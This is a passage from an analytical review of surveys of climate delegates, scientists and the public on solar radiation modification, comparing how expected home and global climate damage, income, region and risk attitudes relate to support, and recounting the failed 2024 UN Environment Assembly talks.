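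Respondents who expected severe damage worldwide but not at home were the least supportive. They made up at least about 19% of respondents, since 49% expected severe global damage and only 30% expected severe damage at home. Probably far fewer expected severe damage only at home, because those who expected worse consequences for the world also tended to expect worse ones at home.

Support was also higher among respondents from countries with larger projected economic losses. Compared with a country that has no projected loss, a projected loss of half of output per head was associated with about 18 points more support for research and between 9 and 10 points more for inclusion and for deployment. This makes the result for respondents' own expectations for their countries more credible, because a pessimistic temperament might affect all of a person's survey answers but cannot affect the economic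 projection for their country.

No similar check exists for global damage, because respondents all face the same global outcome and differ only in what they expect it to be. The estimated global effect is therefore more vulnerable to confounding by other attitudes that go with those expectations. It was also weaker when projected losses replaced respondents' own expectations for their countries: −11 points for inclusion, −9 for research and a statistically insignificant −4 for deployment.

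Projected gains had no clear effect in the main models. National self-interest alone does not easily explain this, because it should make people from countries that benefit from warming oppose SRM more strongly. In one alternative analysis, larger gains were associated with more support for emergency deployment, though a few extreme projections may have distorted that estimate.

Other characteristics also predicted support. With all the controls included, members of the IPCC group were 22 points less likely than the UNFCCC group to support research and 19 points less likely to support deployment. People trained in the natural sciences were 12 points less likely than others to support deployment and 9 points less likely to support inclusion. The strongest predictor of support for inclusion was the importance respondents attached to the other negotiating topics. Each additional point on that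 scale raised the likelihood of support by 33 points. Some respondents may have wanted geoengineering on the agenda simply because they wanted a broad agenda.

The models leave much of the variation unexplained. On a rough measure of fit from 0 (the variables don't help with prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction), they scored 0.18 for inclusion, 0.17 for research and 0.08 for deployment.

### National income

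People in poorer countries tend to expect more damage at home, so the home effect could partly reflect other aspects of living in a poor country. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger tested this by adding income per head to the model. Each additional $10,000 was associated with 5 points less support for inclusion and 7 points less for research, but almost no difference in support for deployment.

Adding income to the model reduced the effect of expecting severe home damage on inclusion from 11 points to 6, and it was no longer significant. The effect on research fell from 25 to 18 but remained clear. The effect on deployment fell only from 11 to 10, but was then significant only at the 10% level. The effect of projected losses weakened similarly. The effect of global damage changed much less, and was −14 for inclusion, −17 for research and −9 for deployment.

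The smaller figures may be too low, because poverty is one of the reasons climate change does so much harm. Poor countries can afford less protection, so controlling for income may remove part of the effect that the study set out to measure. But delegates from poor countries may also favour geoengineering for reasons unrelated to damage, such as the hope of gaining access to research or technology, which would make the larger figures too high. The survey data cannot show which explanation is right. Only the effect on research is large enough to hold under both.

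Results were similar with a different measure of national risk, a University of Notre Dame index that uses 74 variables to rate how vulnerable each country is to climate change and how ready it is to adapt. Respondents from more vulnerable countries were more supportive of inclusion and research, by about one percentage point for each point on the index, but not significantly more supportive of deployment. Because the index includes economic readiness, it overlaps with income. When the model also included income, the index's effect on support for research was significant only at the 10% level, but its effect on support for inclusion remained strong.

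### Changes to the coding

The "don't know" answers matter most for deployment, where they are most common. When Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger counted them as non-support, 73 more respondents entered the deployment model. The effect of severe home damage shrank from 11 points to 9 and was significant only at the 10% level. The effect of projected losses was no longer significant. The effect of global damage barely changed, at −8 points. For research, both damage effects stayed within a point of the original estimates. For inclusion, the published estimates and the number of respondents are the same in both versions, so the comparison provides no additional test.

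Reducing four answers to two also discards information, which an ordered probit model avoids by keeping all four. In that model, the effects on support for research remained strong. Global damage still clearly reduced support for inclusion, while the positive effect of home damage on inclusion became only marginally significant. Home damage still increased support for deployment, but global damage had no significant effect on it. The study's statement that its main results do not change is therefore accurate for research but overstated for deployment.

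As another check, each respondent's three answers were averaged into a single score from 1 to 4. This reduces the noise in individual answers, and the three are correlated closely enough to justify combining them. Expecting severe damage at home raised the score by 0.30, and expecting it worldwide lowered it by 0.35. After controlling for income, the effects were 0.21 and −0.31. All four estimates were statistically significant. The evidence that expected home and global damage have opposite effects is therefore stronger for general attitudes to geoengineering than for emergency deployment in particular.

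Some delegates represent a country of which they are not citizens. When the researchers used citizenship to define every respondent's home country, the effect of severe home damage on inclusion fell from 11 points to 8 and was no longer statistically significant. Respondents' own expectations had not changed, so the drop must have come from emissions per head, the only other variable in that model that depended on the choice of country. The estimated effect on inclusion therefore deserves little weight. The effect on research fell proportionally less, from 25 points to 21.

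### Negotiators and scientists separately

The results for the whole sample come largely from the UNFCCC group, which is the larger one. In that group, expecting severe damage at home raised support for inclusion by 14 points, for research by 27 and for deployment by 15. Expecting severe damage worldwide lowered support for inclusion by 19 points and for research by 21. Its estimated effect on support for deployment was −8 points, which was not statistically significant.

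In the IPCC group, most effects were not significant. Expecting severe damage at home raised support for research by 21 points, but its effects on support for inclusion and deployment were 0 and −1 points. Expecting global damage lowered support for inclusion by 10 points, for research by 14 and for deployment by 15, but only the effect on research was significant at the 10% level. Confidence in pledges made little difference.

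Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger attribute the loss of significance to the small number of scientists, between 114 and 130 respondents, and say the effects have the same direction in both groups. With so few respondents, the margin of error on the global effect for deployment is about 18 points either way, so the scientists could resemble the negotiators or differ from them considerably. But for home damage, the direction is the same only on research. Only the data from the UNFCCC group support the claim that experts who fear for their own country favour emergency deployment.

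### A pattern found in the data

Dannenberg says that the contrast between home and global damage emerged during the analysis, after the results had contradicted the original expectation. Researchers who try several comparisons will sometimes find a significant one by chance, and the usual significance tests do not correct for this. The weaker results, such as those on deployment, are therefore less reliable than their significance levels imply. This matters less for the results on research, where the effects of home and global damage are both far too strong for a few extra comparisons to explain.

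Zitzelsberger and Dannenberg (2019), in *Dataset*, made the data and analysis files public, so others can fit different models to the same answers. A new sample would be a stronger test. Cherry and colleagues later asked another group of climate delegates the questions about support, but the questionnaire they describe did not cover the damage respondents expected.

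## Later surveys of delegates and experts, and what governments say

Cherry and colleagues asked the three support questions from 2015 in a survey of people who had registered for COP 26 in Glasgow (2021) or COP 27 in Sharm el-Sheikh (2022), two of the annual UN climate conferences. They narrowed the questions from geoengineering in general to SAI, and the question about research to public funding for it. Respondents read a short description of SRM and SAI before answering.

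The researchers took names from the provisional lists of participants, searched for email addresses online and sent 22,760 invitations. Of these, 2,925 bounced and 8,147 stayed unopened. In all, 871 people took part, or 4.4% of those whose invitation did not bounce, and 622 of them completed the questionnaire. Among people who opened the email, the rate was about 7.5%. (The article gives 10.7%, apparently by mistake, since that is the result of dividing by the number of unopened emails.)

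Cherry and colleagues cannot rule out that their respondents differ from other delegates, but they are somewhat reassured that their results agree with earlier studies. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the 2015 survey also recruited delegates by email and about as few replied, so both surveys may have attracted the same kinds of people.

### Support by role and region

| | Official delegates | Observers | Respondents from the Global South |
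|---|---|---|---|
| More funding for research | 54.1% | 35.6% | 58.4% |
| Emergency deployment | 44.6% | 28.0% | 44.1% |
| Inclusion in negotiations | 49.7% | 31.3% | 52.2% |

Official delegates represent a country, while observers come from non-governmental organisations, intergovernmental bodies and the UN. The last column overlaps with the other two because it includes respondents in any role from the UN's African, Asia-Pacific, and Latin American and Caribbean groups.

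Official delegates were about as favourable to research and inclusion as the 2015 sample, in which roughly half supported research and a little over two fifths supported inclusion. But emergency deployment went from the most popular of the three in 2015 to the least popular in the later survey. Support may have fallen, or the change may reflect the wording, since the later question named SAI while the 2015 respondents could think of geoengineering more broadly. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the two surveys alone.

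Observers were the least supportive group. Because 84% of them came from the Global North, compared with 52% of official delegates, region may explain part of the gap between the two groups. Engineers were the strongest supporters of SAI, while natural and social scientists were far less supportive. Natural scientists were also less supportive in 2015.

Cherry and colleagues suggest that delegates from the Global South may be more supportive because their countries expect a disproportionate share of climate damage. That would fit the 2015 finding on home-country damage, but their survey cannot confirm this explanation. The questionnaire they describe measures support for SAI, as in 2015, and also covers knowledge of SAI, negotiations, likely international responses and the respondent's background. It does not ask about expected damage, so the survey cannot repeat the 2015 test of home damage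 against global damage.

Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger filled this gap with economic projections, but that is not possible here because the survey asked for respondents' UN regional group instead of their country, to keep them anonymous. Region is a poor substitute for expected damage because the Asia-Pacific group alone includes low-lying island states, Japan and Saudi Arabia.

Another possible explanation for the regional gap is that respondents in the survey had different expectations about governance. Among those from the Global South, 34% thought the world was likely to create an effective system for governing SAI, compared with 11.1% of those from the Global North. People who expect good governance should expect fewer harmful side effects, and so be more willing to consider SAI even if they expect no more climate damage than others do.

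### The reasons delegates gave

The researchers asked respondents why they favoured or opposed SAI in a climate emergency, and allowed several answers. *Understanding Public and Expert Perspectives on Solar Radiation Modification*, a 2025 set of slides by Cherry, Kallbekken and McEvoy, lists all the reasons.

| Opponents | | Supporters | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too risky | 81% | Buys time to cut emissions | 61% |
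| Would weaken emission cuts | 68% | May be the only option | 39% |
| Moral or ethical problems | 60% | Costs less | 28% |
| Hard to stop | 49% | Less risky | 23% |
| Too costly | 22% | | |

Most opponents objected that SAI is risky. This reason belongs in a comparison of harms and benefits, because a risky technology has large expected side effects. Some also feared that SAI would weaken emission cuts. To include that fear, the simple model would have to let SAI lower the chance that mitigation succeeds, which it treats as fixed. The 60% who cited moral problems may include people whom no estimate of damage would persuade.

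SAI's low price attracted few supporters. Most saw it as a way to gain time for mitigation, and only 39% said it might be the only option. So emergency deployment appeals to many people who still expect to rely mainly on emission cuts.

### Sanctions and conflict after unilateral action

Respondents then considered a country that starts, on its own, to develop the capacity to deploy SAI. They judged how likely it was that at least one other country would respond in each of five ways. The shares who considered each response likely or very likely were

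- a similar programme, 79.7%
- countermeasures, 53.4%
- diplomatic sanctions, 34.6%
- trade sanctions, 30.1%
- military action, 11.6%.

When the country instead announced that it would start deployment immediately, more respondents expected the harsher responses. About 26% thought military action likely.

The question did not define "military action." Cherry and colleagues note that it could range from a mild measure to a worldwide conflict over the climate, and that earlier writers mostly meant attacks on the deployment itself, such as shooting down the aircraft. Some of those writers thought military action unlikely because all sides would have strong reasons to negotiate. The 26% is the share of delegates who worry about force, not the probability of war.

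Most respondents expected countermeasures even when capacity was only being built, and that prospect could deter a free driver. But more of them expected imitation, which could lead to a race to develop the technology instead of restraint.

Delegates who worked for government organisations were less likely to expect a military response to capacity building than those from research institutions, and less likely to expect trade sanctions than those from "other" organisations. If governments share this view, the threat of sanctions will deter them less than one would expect from the overall figures. The evidence is thin, because the researchers compared many groups on many outcomes and several of the differences were borderline statistically significant.

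Delegates were also pessimistic about formal negotiations on SAI. If the UNFCCC took up the subject, 65.8% expected more conflict between countries in the talks, 61.4% thought deployment would become more likely, and 46.2% expected the Paris Agreement's emission targets to become harder to reach. Respondents from the Global North were more pessimistic on all three points.

Half of the official delegates nevertheless wanted SAI in the negotiations. Cherry and colleagues suggest that some of them consider an ungoverned technology worse than a difficult negotiation. Fewer than one in five of all respondents expected effective governance to emerge. Jinnah and Dove (2025) take a more favourable view of existing arrangements. In *Solar radiation management*, their history of the subject from 2006 to 2024, they argue that SRM governance is quite rich, although writers often portray SRM as ungoverned.

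### Scientists outside the negotiations

Climate scientists have mostly been less supportive of SRM than delegates have. *New Scientist* invited nearly 800 researchers who had contributed to the latest IPCC assessment to take an anonymous online poll, and 120 replied. The results appear in *Experts weigh in on SRM*, a graphic from SRM360, a website about the technology. 21% agreed that the world should consider deploying SRM if warming was certain to pass 2 °C, while 64% disagreed.

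Among IPCC respondents with an opinion in 2015, 52% had favoured emergency deployment. The comparison does not show that support collapsed, because the conditions differ. The 2015 question described a catastrophe that emission cuts could no longer prevent, whereas the world could pass 2 °C of warming, a limit governments have agreed on, without any single event that people would recognise as an emergency.

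SRM360's *Climate Scientists Expect SRM Deployment Attempt This Century* (2025) reports that a third of the poll's respondents said poor progress on emission cuts had made them more supportive of SRM research. The simple model predicts this, but in 2015 the experts with the least confidence in national pledges were the least supportive of research. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns how people say their own views have changed, while the second compares different people at a single time. A generally pessimistic scientist could become somewhat more open to SRM and still be less open than an optimistic colleague.

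Two thirds of those polled expected a country or private group to attempt large-scale deployment this century. When asked to pick the most serious risks, 80% chose unknown consequences, 74% environmental consequences, 72% social or political consequences and 68% reduced support for emission cuts. Almost half supported small outdoor experiments. One in ten had avoided contributing to SRM research to protect their professional reputation, so fear of disapproval may also discourage scientists from expressing support in public.

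Interviews in India and the United States found even less enthusiasm. *Expert Perceptions of the Viability and Importance of Solar Geoengineering* (Kravitz et al., 2026) reports on 63 climate experts interviewed in June and July 2021, 30 in India and 33 in the United States. The team approached nearly 200 people, whom it found through its own contacts, online searches and recommendations from the first interviewees. Most of the experts interviewed worked on mitigation or adaptation and had no special knowledge of SRM.

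Only two of the 63 experts, both in India, said solar geoengineering should play a role in their country's response to climate change. More than a third said it should not, and most of the rest were undecided or declined to give a view. The experts also divided 100 points among mitigation, adaptation, carbon dioxide removal and solar geoengineering by priority. The Americans gave solar geoengineering 3 points on average and the Indians gave it fewer than 5. More than two fifths of the experts gave it none.

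This exercise is a harder test of support for SRM than the delegate surveys, because someone who would accept SRM in an emergency, or who wants more research on it, could reasonably give it no points in a list of current priorities. Some interviewees described it as a last resort, and 25 said it needed more research or testing.

The interviews also recorded how much warming each expert expected. The median Indian expert thought 2.5 °C likely by 2050, compared with 2 °C for the median American. The Indian experts were also marginally more open to solar geoengineering, but many other differences between the two countries could explain this. Kravitz and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to establish such correlations. The warming estimates are also global, so they don't measure the damage each expert expected at home.

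Irvine, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Expert judgements on solar geoengineering research priorities and challenges*, asked 72 SRM specialists to design an ideal climate scenario. About 70% of those with fewer than ten publications on the subject included some solar geoengineering, compared with only 40% of those with ten or more. They report that the sample included two thirds of all scientists in the more published group. That coverage is unusually good, but the field is small, so the comparison is based on only a few dozen people. The difference suggests that working on SRM for a long time does not automatically turn scientists into advocates. Both groups were still far more willing to include solar geoengineering than the general climate experts in India and the United States.

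Dai, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *US and Chinese climate experts share judgements on solar geoengineering*, compared experts from two countries that could each deploy SAI alone. They selected experts who had participated in IPCC reports, and their main finding was that the two national groups agreed. If this agreement extends to officials, the two countries' differing interests do not inevitably produce different expert advice. But scientists who work on IPCC reports share a literature and a professional culture, which would tend to make their answers more similar.

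Across these studies, the share of experts who favour SRM depends heavily on which experts are surveyed and what they are asked to endorse. None of the published results compares expected damage at home with expected damage worldwide, so the 2015 finding has not yet been replicated among experts.

### The failed talks in Nairobi

Delegates' survey answers are their personal views. Governments have stated their positions most fully at the UN Environment Assembly, which meets in Nairobi every two years and sets the UN Environment Programme's agenda. In early 2024 Switzerland proposed that the programme convene an expert group to assess existing knowledge of SRM, including its risks, benefits, ethics and control. A similar Swiss proposal, which also covered carbon dioxide removal, had failed in 2019 because the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it.

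McLaren and Corry attended the negotiations as observers and describe them in *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*. The United States, supported by Saudi Arabia and Japan, wanted a scientific assessment led by the World Climate Research Programme, a body linked to the World Meteorological Organization. American negotiators resisted any assessment of governance or of social, legal and security risks, arguing that it was premature.

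African governments negotiated as a bloc. They wanted the text to acknowledge calls for a moratorium and to refer to an August 2023 decision by African environment ministers calling for a global mechanism for the "non-use" of SRM. They also wanted better access to information, but only if it did not legitimise unrestricted research and development. Fiji, Vanuatu and Pakistan, all highly vulnerable to climate change, broadly supported them. Mexico was concerned about unauthorised experiments because it regarded Make Sunsets' balloon launches as violating its sovereignty.

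Negotiators cut the proposal back until it asked only for a paper on options for a repository of information about SRM, but they still could not agree, and Switzerland withdrew the text. The African states could not accept a role for the World Meteorological Organization or wording that seemed to approve new SRM activities. The United States did not want to collect submissions from governments and interest groups before the scientific information was ready. The language on precaution was too strong for the United States and too weak for the African states, Pakistan, Mexico and the Pacific islands.

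The assembly tries to decide by consensus, so a minority can block a resolution that most governments would accept. The collapse is therefore weak evidence of how many countries favour an assessment, and the positions they took are a better guide.

African opposition has since hardened. In July 2025 the environment ministers repeated their call for a non-use agreement. *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?* (Hassan, 2025) reports that they also urged African states to work towards a resolution at the UN General Assembly, and that civil society was largely absent from the process. ETC Group's *Victory at AMCEN!* (2025) reports that no African country challenged the text. ETC Group lobbied for the decision and had an interest in presenting it as unanimous, but EnviroNews Nigeria also reports that the ministers' declaration reaffirmed their rejection of solar geoengineering.

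At the next Environment Assembly, in December 2025, SRM was not on the formal agenda and no government submitted a draft resolution on it, though participants discussed it in side events and corridors (Hassan and Thompson 2025, *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*).

### Do governments' positions follow expected damage?

In Nairobi, African states, Pakistan and the Pacific islands were among the strongest critics of SRM, even though they expect more climate damage than most. Governments' support for SRM therefore does not seem to rise in proportion to the damage they expect. McLaren and Corry conclude that it is disingenuous, or at least premature, to claim that vulnerable countries are demanding SRM.

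Opposition comes from governments and parliaments with very different exposure to climate change, so damage does not reliably produce opposition either. The European Parliament, which represents much richer countries, called for an international non-use agreement in November 2023, according to *Statements of Public Agencies*, a list compiled by campaigners for such an agreement. The United States and Saudi Arabia were not asking to deploy SRM. In McLaren and Corry's reading, the major powers did not seem to want even to develop the technology, but wanted to stay free to act later.

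A state's ability to deploy SRM may explain its position better than the climate damage it expects. A state that could run its own SAI programme gains from keeping the option open. A vulnerable state without the aircraft or money would have to live with a programme that someone else designed, which might reduce its rainfall. In the simple model, such a state has a high DL, which favours SRM, but also a high SL, the side effects it expects at home. It can therefore expect severe climate damage and still reject SRM without contradiction, especially if it doubts it would have any say over the injections.

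Cherry and colleagues counter that a non-use agreement would do nothing to protect the Global South from climate damage, and that most signatories of the 2022 academic proposal for one are from the Global North. This is a fair criticism of the academic campaign, but it has less force against African ministers, who adopted the position themselves.

The ministers' stance conflicts less than it seems to with the delegate survey, in which 58.4% of respondents from the Global South supported more funding for SAI research and 52.2% wanted SAI in the negotiations. A delegate may want SAI in the negotiations in order to ban it. The survey's Global South category also includes many states beyond those that backed non-use, and both countries that sided with the United States in Nairobi.

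The remaining difference may come from how the two groups expressed their positions. Delegates answered anonymously as individuals, while environment ministers adopted a joint text, which can conceal disagreement. Finance or foreign ministries might have written a different text. Neither shows what a particular African government would do if someone offered to cool the planet during a severe drought.

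## Public support across countries

People in the Global South tend to support SRM more than people in richer countries do. The largest international public surveys found this difference, and there is a similar one among delegates to the climate talks. The surveys provide less evidence on the pattern Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger found among experts, because none compares the effect of expecting damage at home with that of expecting damage worldwide.

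### Samples and levels of support

Baum, Fritz and colleagues (2024), in *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies across the Global North*, surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries, with at least 1,000 in each. They randomly assigned each respondent to receive information about one of three groups of technologies, so only about a third judged SRM. The SRM technologies were SAI, marine cloud brightening and sunshades in space. Respondents rated their support for research, small field trials and broad deployment on a scale from 1 ("strictly reject") to 5 ("fully support").

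*Climate beliefs, climate technologies and transformation pathways* (Fritz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, uses the survey answers of a little over 22,000 people in 22 of these countries. It combines them with 44 focus groups, one urban and one rural in each country, with 323 participants in all. Because both articles use the same survey, their findings don't independently confirm each other.

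*Public opinion about solar radiation management* (Contzen, Perlaviciute and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2019 survey of 4,583 students and 2,248 members of the general public in 20 countries. Respondents first read the main arguments for and against stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). The only general-public sample from the Global South was 170 people in Iran, so the evidence on that region comes mostly from students in Argentina, Brazil, China, Iran and Nigeria.

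*Public attitudes to solar radiation modification* (Sugiyama, Asayama and colleagues, 2023) reports an early 2022 survey of about 600 people each in Australia, India, Japan and the Philippines. Half of the Indian respondents had a graduate degree, so the Indian sample was far from typical of the country.

SRM is less popular than most other ways of intervening in the climate. Baum and colleagues found the strongest support for planting forests and the weakest for the three forms of SRM and for enhanced weathering, which uses crushed rock to absorb carbon dioxide. In Contzen and colleagues' survey, the average respondent found SRM marginally acceptable, and no country's average was on the unacceptable side of the scale. But the average respondent expected SRM to be only slightly effective and to do slightly more harm than good to people and nature. Contzen and colleagues call this "conditional,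 reluctant acceptance", meaning that people might tolerate SRM as a last resort.

### Expected harm and worry

The surveys measured expectations in different ways, and none used a separate question about damage to the respondent's country.

| | Harm close to the respondent | Climate change in general | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues; Fritz and colleagues | How much it will harm them personally | How worried they are | Whether SRM would weaken the motivation to cut emissions |
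| Contzen and colleagues | Whether it will affect the area they live in | Whether it will have very serious consequences | Whether SRM would change politicians' and citizens' efforts to cut emissions |
| Sugiyama and colleagues | How concerned they are about personal harm in their lifetime | How worried they are | A random scenario in which emission cuts are succeeding or failing |

Expectations of personal harm from climate change vary widely between countries. In Turkey, 94% of respondents expected it to harm them at least somewhat, compared with 28% in Norway. Fritz and colleagues found that in almost every combination of country and technology, people who expected more personal harm were more supportive of broad deployment, as were people who worried more about climate change. Support was also higher in countries where more people expected harm, and this link was stronger for SRM than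 for planting forests.

The result for personal harm agrees with the simple cost-benefit model and with the 2015 finding on home-country damage. But personal harm is narrower than damage to one's country. A farmer in a rich country may expect more personal harm than a wealthy person in a poor country.

Worry is an even poorer substitute for expected global damage, because people can worry about themselves, their country or the world. Fritz and colleagues also analyzed harm and worry separately. Since the two are usually correlated, the estimate for each partly reflects the effect of the other.

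A simple comparison of people who do and don't expect severe global damage can hide most of that expectation's effect. In 2015, the effects on support for research were +25 points for expecting severe damage at home and −19 for expecting it worldwide. Suppose that everyone who expected severe damage at home (30% of the sample) also expected it worldwide (49%). Then 61% of those who expected severe global damage also expected it at home, and none of the others did. The simple comparison would show a difference of −19 + 0.61 × 25, or about −4 points.

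If the public followed the experts' pattern equally closely, worry about the world should show little connection with support when analysed alone. Fritz and colleagues instead found a clearly positive connection. This suggests that fear for the world does not reduce support among the public as it did among experts, but the evidence is weak because worry includes fear for oneself.

In the focus groups, a participant from rural Norway was only moderately concerned for their own sake but very concerned about future generations and people in more exposed places. Experts with a similar outlook, who expected severe damage worldwide but not at home, were the least supportive in 2015. If many people in rich countries think like this participant, that could explain part of the lower support there, but no published analysis of the survey tests this explanation.

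Contzen and colleagues (2024) came closer to a test. Respondents rated four statements, listed in supplementary information B of the paper: that climate change is real, that humans are its main cause, that "The negative consequences of climate change will be very serious", and that "The area I live in will be negatively influenced by climate change". The researchers averaged all four ratings into a single score for belief in global warming, which combines local and general harm. Reanalyzing the data with the last two statements kept separate could show whether the experts' pattern appears in 20 countries.

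The combined score was only weakly linked to acceptance of SRM. A one-standard-deviation increase in belief was associated with an increase in acceptance of 0.15 standard deviations among students and 0.17 among the general public. Among students, the figure ranged from about 0.36 in Nigeria and Ireland to roughly zero in Brazil, Taiwan and Switzerland (*Public opinion about solar radiation management*, 2024, Supplementary information E).

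Beliefs about SRM itself mattered much more. Among students, the corresponding figure was 0.78 for the belief that SRM would be good for people and nature, and 0.59 for the belief that it would limit warming. The first figure is probably inflated because the questions overlap. Respondents rated SRM from "very bad" to "very good" for nature, and then rated its use on the same scale as part of the measure of acceptance. Even so, the gap suggests that views about SRM's side effects divide people more than views about climate damage do.

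Respondents also said separately whether SRM would be harmful or beneficial for humans and for themselves personally. These answers could have shown whether people care more about side effects at home or worldwide, but the researchers averaged them too.

### Trust in emission cuts

Among the 2015 experts, those with more confidence in national pledges were more supportive of SRM, contrary to the simple model. None of the surveys of the public reports a direct measure of this confidence. Baum et al. and Contzen et al. asked whether SRM would weaken efforts to cut emissions, but a person's answer doesn't show whether they expect the cuts to succeed. Contzen et al. found that people who thought SRM would weaken these efforts accepted it less.

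Sugiyama and colleagues instead ran an experiment in which each respondent saw one of two descriptions of 2030. In one, countries were cutting emissions together and a small SRM programme would supplement the cuts. In the other, the cuts had failed and a large programme would try to limit warming to 1.5 °C. The choice of scenario affected support much less than the respondent's country did, although the simple model predicts more support when mitigation fails.

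This is weak evidence against the prediction. On most questions about what they had just read, fewer than half of respondents answered correctly. When mitigation failed in the scenarios, the SRM programme was also larger, so fear of larger side effects could have cancelled any extra support.

Two other results fit the model better. Cherry and colleagues report that high temperatures in 2024 and the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement increased Americans' support for SAI, for both research funding and emergency use. An earlier six-country study by Visschers and colleagues, cited by Fritz and colleagues, found that people in countries doing less about climate change viewed SRM more favourably. Neither result shows that, within a country, people who distrust emission cuts are more supportive of SRM than people who trust them.

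### Why support is higher in the Global South

Baum and colleagues found more support in the Global South than in the Global North for every technology except planting forests. The two regions also differed in other ways that could explain the difference in support.

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of respondents | 45 | 37 |
| Concern about climate change (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 4.1 |
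| Expected personal harm (1 to 4) | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Experienced a major natural disaster in the last three years | 33% | 53% |
| Belief that science and technology can solve climate change (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.8 |

Age was the strongest of these explanations. Once Baum and colleagues accounted for the average age in each country, whether a country was in the North or the South no longer made a significant difference. They concluded that a young population may matter more than region.

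But this analysis compares countries, and countries with younger populations also differ from older ones in many other ways. Among individuals in Contzen and colleagues' survey, age was only weakly related to views on SRM. Average age may therefore partly be a proxy for poverty or faith in technology. *Demographics shape public preferences for carbon dioxide removal and solar geoengineering interventions*, which also covers 30 countries, reports that people in poverty are more supportive of climate interventions in almost all of them.

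Exposure to climate change is a more obvious explanation, and the higher expectation of personal harm in the South supports it, but it does not explain everything. Nigeria was the most vulnerable country in Contzen and colleagues' study, yet its students were among neither the most nor the least favourable to SRM. Contzen and colleagues suggest that people's perceptions of their country's vulnerability may not match experts' ratings. The division into North and South is also crude. Contzen and colleagues classify both Mexico and Kazakhstan as northern, although the two countries had some of the highest and lowest acceptance in the study.

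People in the South also expect SRM to do less damage. In Baum and colleagues' survey, they were more likely than northerners to consider it safe and environmentally friendly, and less worried about unintended side effects. Contzen and colleagues think this probably explains the greater acceptance in the South. In the simple model's terms, southern respondents may expect both more damage from climate change (D) and smaller side effects from SRM (S). Both would raise support, so greater support in the South does not by itself mean that people there are more desperate.

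### Support with reservations

In the 30-country survey, respondents in the Global South were more supportive of SRM than those in the Global North. They were also more likely to think that it would distribute risks unequally between rich and poor countries and weaken the motivation to cut emissions.

Such support was mixed in the four Asia-Pacific countries. Sugiyama and colleagues called SRM "climate engineering" in their questions. The table gives the share of respondents who were very concerned about personal harm, followed by the shares who agreed strongly or somewhat with each statement.

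| | India | Philippines | Australia | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about personal harm | 69% | 72% | 23% | 24% |
| We should use it as soon as possible | 79% | 72% | 48% | 35% |
| We should never use it, whatever the situation | 44% | 29% | 28% | 19% |
| We should not use it because it may harm the environment | 54% | 38% | 42% | 27% |
| We should not think of using it because it will weaken the motivation to cut emissions | 56% | 41% | 37% | 23% |
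| Research will lead to its use, whatever the public thinks | 77% | 75% | 60% | 39% |

The two countries with the most concern about personal harm also had the most support for immediate use. Sugiyama and colleagues do not report whether the same individuals gave both answers, so the pattern could come from other differences between the countries.

In India, 79% of respondents wanted to use SRM as soon as possible and 44% said that nobody should ever use it, so at least 23% agreed with both. Some were probably inclined to agree with any statement. Others may have wanted relief from the heat but felt deeply uneasy about the method. Either way, the 79% does not measure firm support. In Japan, more than half neither agreed nor disagreed with immediate use, so the low figures there reflect indecision more than opposition.

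India and the Philippines also have the highest shares of people who believe that research will lead to deployment regardless of public opinion. People who consider deployment inevitable may favour it even if they don't feel that anyone has asked for permission.

In the focus groups, participants from the Global South talked more about the need to relieve the effects of climate change, which many of them already felt. One participant described how people who sell beans and maize at a Kenyan market can lose stock to rain and supplies to heat. Groups hoped that SRM would protect harvests but feared that it would help farming in some regions and harm it in others.

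Participants in Kenya, Nigeria and the Dominican Republic worried about depending on richer countries, and doubted that poorer countries could deploy SRM themselves or influence the states that could. Some nevertheless hoped that capable countries would act on behalf of vulnerable ones, and compared this to development aid. They also wanted countries without the technology to have a say in decisions. The Chinese and Indian groups, by contrast, did not mention conflict between great powers, and some participants thought SRM might give developing countries more room to industrialise.

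Many southern groups favoured small outdoor experiments, but often because they expected the experiments to reveal SRM's effects on whole regions. Small experiments cannot do that, because only something close to full deployment could show how SAI changes rainfall around the world. Some of this support therefore rests on a misunderstanding and might fade if the experiments were explained better. Focus groups also cannot measure how common a view is, and the organisers had excluded people who denied climate change.

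Most people can consider SRM unfair and still accept it. In nearly all the countries Contzen and colleagues surveyed, respondents expected its costs and benefits to be unequal, and this was their strongest criticism. Those who expected more inequality were less accepting, but the connection disappeared once the researchers accounted for respondents' other beliefs about SRM. The researchers did not ask whether respondents expected their own country to lose. Someone in a country that stands to gain could describe the effects as very unequal and have no personal reason to object. None of these surveys varied which countries would gain or lose, which would be the most direct way to separate concern for one's own country from concern for fairness.

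Public opinion in the South also seems to differ from the African environment ministers' call for non-use. Baum and colleagues asked which policies respondents considered necessary before anyone used the technology. For SRM, 61% of southerners chose government funding for research and development, compared with 45% of northerners. An international ban or moratorium was among the least popular choices in both regions. However, the question was worded as if use would follow, which makes a ban an odd answer. More respondents might have supported the ministers' position if they had been asked whether SRM should go ahead at all.

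### Patience and attitudes to risk

SAI would work sooner than emission cuts, but its effects are less certain. Cherry and colleagues therefore expected people's attitudes to time and risk to influence which of the two they prefer. In September 2025 they presented preliminary results from a survey of 1,022 US residents, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity.

The researchers measured patience by offering respondents choices between a sum of money in one month and a larger sum in five months. The median respondent required interest of about 5% a month to wait, or roughly 80% a year with compounding. They measured attitudes to risk with choices between a fixed payment and a lottery, and most respondents were risk-averse. Respondents then gave their views on government funding for SAI research and on emergency deployment.

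The more patient people were, the less they supported SAI, on both questions. Patience made no difference to their support for measures to cut emissions, such as a carbon tax. This is slightly surprising, because patient people should value the later benefits of emission cuts more. One possible explanation is that people see emission cuts as a matter of duty or political identity and SAI as a quick remedy. Conservatives were less supportive of all four emission measures but no less supportive of SAI, which fits the idea that Americans do not yet judge SAI along party lines.

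Risk-averse people were also less supportive of SAI, both for research and in an emergency, and more supportive of emission standards and of funding the move away from fossil fuels. Risk aversion could have raised or lowered support for SAI, but these Americans responded as if SAI were the greater danger, even in a climate emergency.

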